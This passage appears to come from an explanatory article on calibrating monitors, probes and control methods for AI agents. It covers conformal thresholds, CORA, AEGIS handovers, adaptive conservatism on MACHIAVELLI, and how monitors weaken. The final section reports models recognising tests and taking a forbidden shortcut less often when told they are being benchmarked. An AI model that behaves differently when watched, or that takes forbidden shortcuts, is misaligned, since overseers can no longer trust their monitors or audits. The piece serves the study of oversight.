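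In one experiment, GPT-5.4 judged whether language models had complied with unsafe requests, and human labels served as the audits. On 7,040 responses, the escaped share was close to the target for all three versions of the method. On a smaller set of 1,361 responses, it was slightly above the target for two of the three. The theorem allows much larger gaps than these on the smaller set, because that set contains only about 290 errors.

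The method assumes that the auditor is always right. If clinicians miss some of the model's mistakes, those mistakes stay in the record and are not counted. The hospital can also estimate selective risk from the same spot-checks, but would need a separate bound to certify it.

### Agents that act over many steps

The steps an AI agent takes within a task are neither independent nor exchangeable, even if the tasks never change, because each action affects the situation the agent faces next.

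Schirmer and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a whole sequence as one case. A safe sequence counts as one false alarm if its score falls below the threshold at any step, so the dependence between steps doesn't matter. With 200 safe calibration sequences and a 5% limit on the average false alarm rate, for example, the threshold may trigger alarms on at most 9 of them. Future safe sequences will then trigger alarms at an average rate no higher than the limit, provided they are exchangeable with the calibration sequences. The method needs labels for whole sequences before deployment, but no feedback afterwards.

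On mathematical problems, the monitor caught wrong solutions about halfway through on average. With false alarms limited to 30%, it caught more than 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions when it used scores from a separate model trained to check mathematical steps, and about half when it used the probability that Mistral assigned to its own words. Schirmer and colleagues didn't test an activation probe, but the same calibration would work for one.

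CORA, a phone agent by Feng and colleagues, limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions. A small classifier reads the hidden state of a model that has seen the screen, the user's goal and the proposed action, and estimates whether the action would be harmful. Calibration requires a harm label for every step. A 1% limit allows an average of 0.2 harmful actions in a task with 20 proposed actions, so up to one task in five could contain a harmful action.

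CORA's guarantee also assumes that actions are exchangeable. Feng and colleagues reduce the dependence between actions by keeping each trajectory's actions in the same part of the data, but blocking an action still changes what the agent does next. On 150 tasks designed to invite harm, CORA's harm rate was 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, a phone agent running without a safeguard. A limit on harm therefore doesn't ensure less harm than having no safeguard, since AutoGLM could have carried out every action and still met any limit above 3.58%. CORA did much better at judging when to step in, with an F1 score (which combines missed and unnecessary interventions) of 85% compared with 40%.

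A probe can also trigger a handover before a task fails. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tests this on a simulated robot arm. A model with 450 million parameters controls the arm, and a probe reads the model's activations at each step to predict whether the attempt will fail. If the probe's score is above a threshold, a stronger model with about 4.1 billion parameters takes over for at least 30 steps. Chen set the threshold so that about 10% of steps in successful calibration attempts would trigger a handover, which required knowing only whether each calibration attempt succeeded. Because the steps within an attempt are correlated, Chen does not claim a guarantee for whole attempts.

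Over the first 30% of an attempt, the probe's AUROC was 0.764. Chen then ran the same 700 starting situations under several rules for when the stronger model takes over. With the probe, the stronger model was in control for 38% of steps, and the rules in the second and third rows of the table gave it control for about the same share.

| When the stronger model takes over | Failures recovered, of 646 | Successes lost, of 54 | Successes in total, of 700 |
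|---|---|---|---|
| When the probe gives a warning | 65 (10.1%) | 10 | 109 |
| At similar times, ignoring the probe | 30 (4.6%) | 17 | 67 |
| At random steps | 33 (5.1%) | 10 | 77 |
| Always | 206 (31.9%) | 8 | 252 |

The probe's timing doubled the number of recovered failures, but nine in ten failures remained. A handover can also ruin an attempt that would have succeeded. Chen cites a study of language models in which a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 led to interventions that reduced task success by 26 percentage points. Another comparison method, which returned to an earlier state and tried again, recovered 15.5% of failures. The paper is inconsistent about whether the weak model or a stronger one made those new attempts, so it is unclear whether handing over control was the best response to a warning.

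### Limiting the long-run loss

A different approach gives up exchangeability and learns from each outcome. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build on conformal decision theory, which adjusts how cautious a system is after every action. In their method, an agent scores several candidate actions by usefulness, and one candidate is always a safe fallback. A group of weaker models scores the same candidates. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's scores. The system picks the action with the highest

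usefulness − λ · penalty

A high λ makes the system choose the fallback. After each action, the operator observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

With a target α of 5%, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95η and a safe action lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 safe actions cancel one bad one. Adding up these changes over T actions gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

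λ can't rise once it is high enough to force the fallback, because the fallback never causes a loss. The last term therefore has an upper limit that shrinks toward zero as T grows, whatever situations the agent meets, even if an opponent picks them. The guarantee consists only of this limit, and it requires feedback on every action. A bounded delay in feedback only slows the convergence, and noise that averages to zero adds a margin that also shrinks.

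Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for harm, deception and other ethical violations. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Rule | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
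| No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The small overshoots fit the formula. With η = 0.1 and 100 steps, each increase of 0.1 in λ adds one percentage point to the average loss. In the experiment, a language model counted the violations of every available action, and these counts determined both the loss and the fallback. But in an ordinary deployment, finding out whether an action did harm may take an audit, and some tasks have no option that is always safe.

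Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The system becomes more cautious only after a loss, and a long-run limit of 1% permits one disaster in every 100 actions. The operator needs a check on irreversible actions before the agent carries them out.

### When models recognise tests

Calibration cases for hazard probes often come from tests, because serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, these cases aren't exchangeable with real ones, even if the operator carefully matches their topics and formats.

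The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

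Models are also becoming more aware of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they treated a situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The audit found strong signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

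A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. On a task that offered a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single environment.

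Suppose a company calibrated a monitor on runs like those with the extra sentence, and the monitor catches 80% of shortcuts in any setting. It would miss a shortcut in 1.4% of test runs. If the agent took shortcuts in 34% of real tasks, the monitor would miss one in 6.8% of them, nearly five times as many. It might also catch less than 80% of shortcuts in real tasks, because a probe trained on test cases could have learned to respond to features of the tests.

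Random audits of real work avoid part of this problem. If the company picks tasks for audit only after the agent has finished them, the agent's behaviour can't depend on which tasks people will check. But it takes many audits to find rare misbehaviour. If 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, the company would have to audit about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful task.
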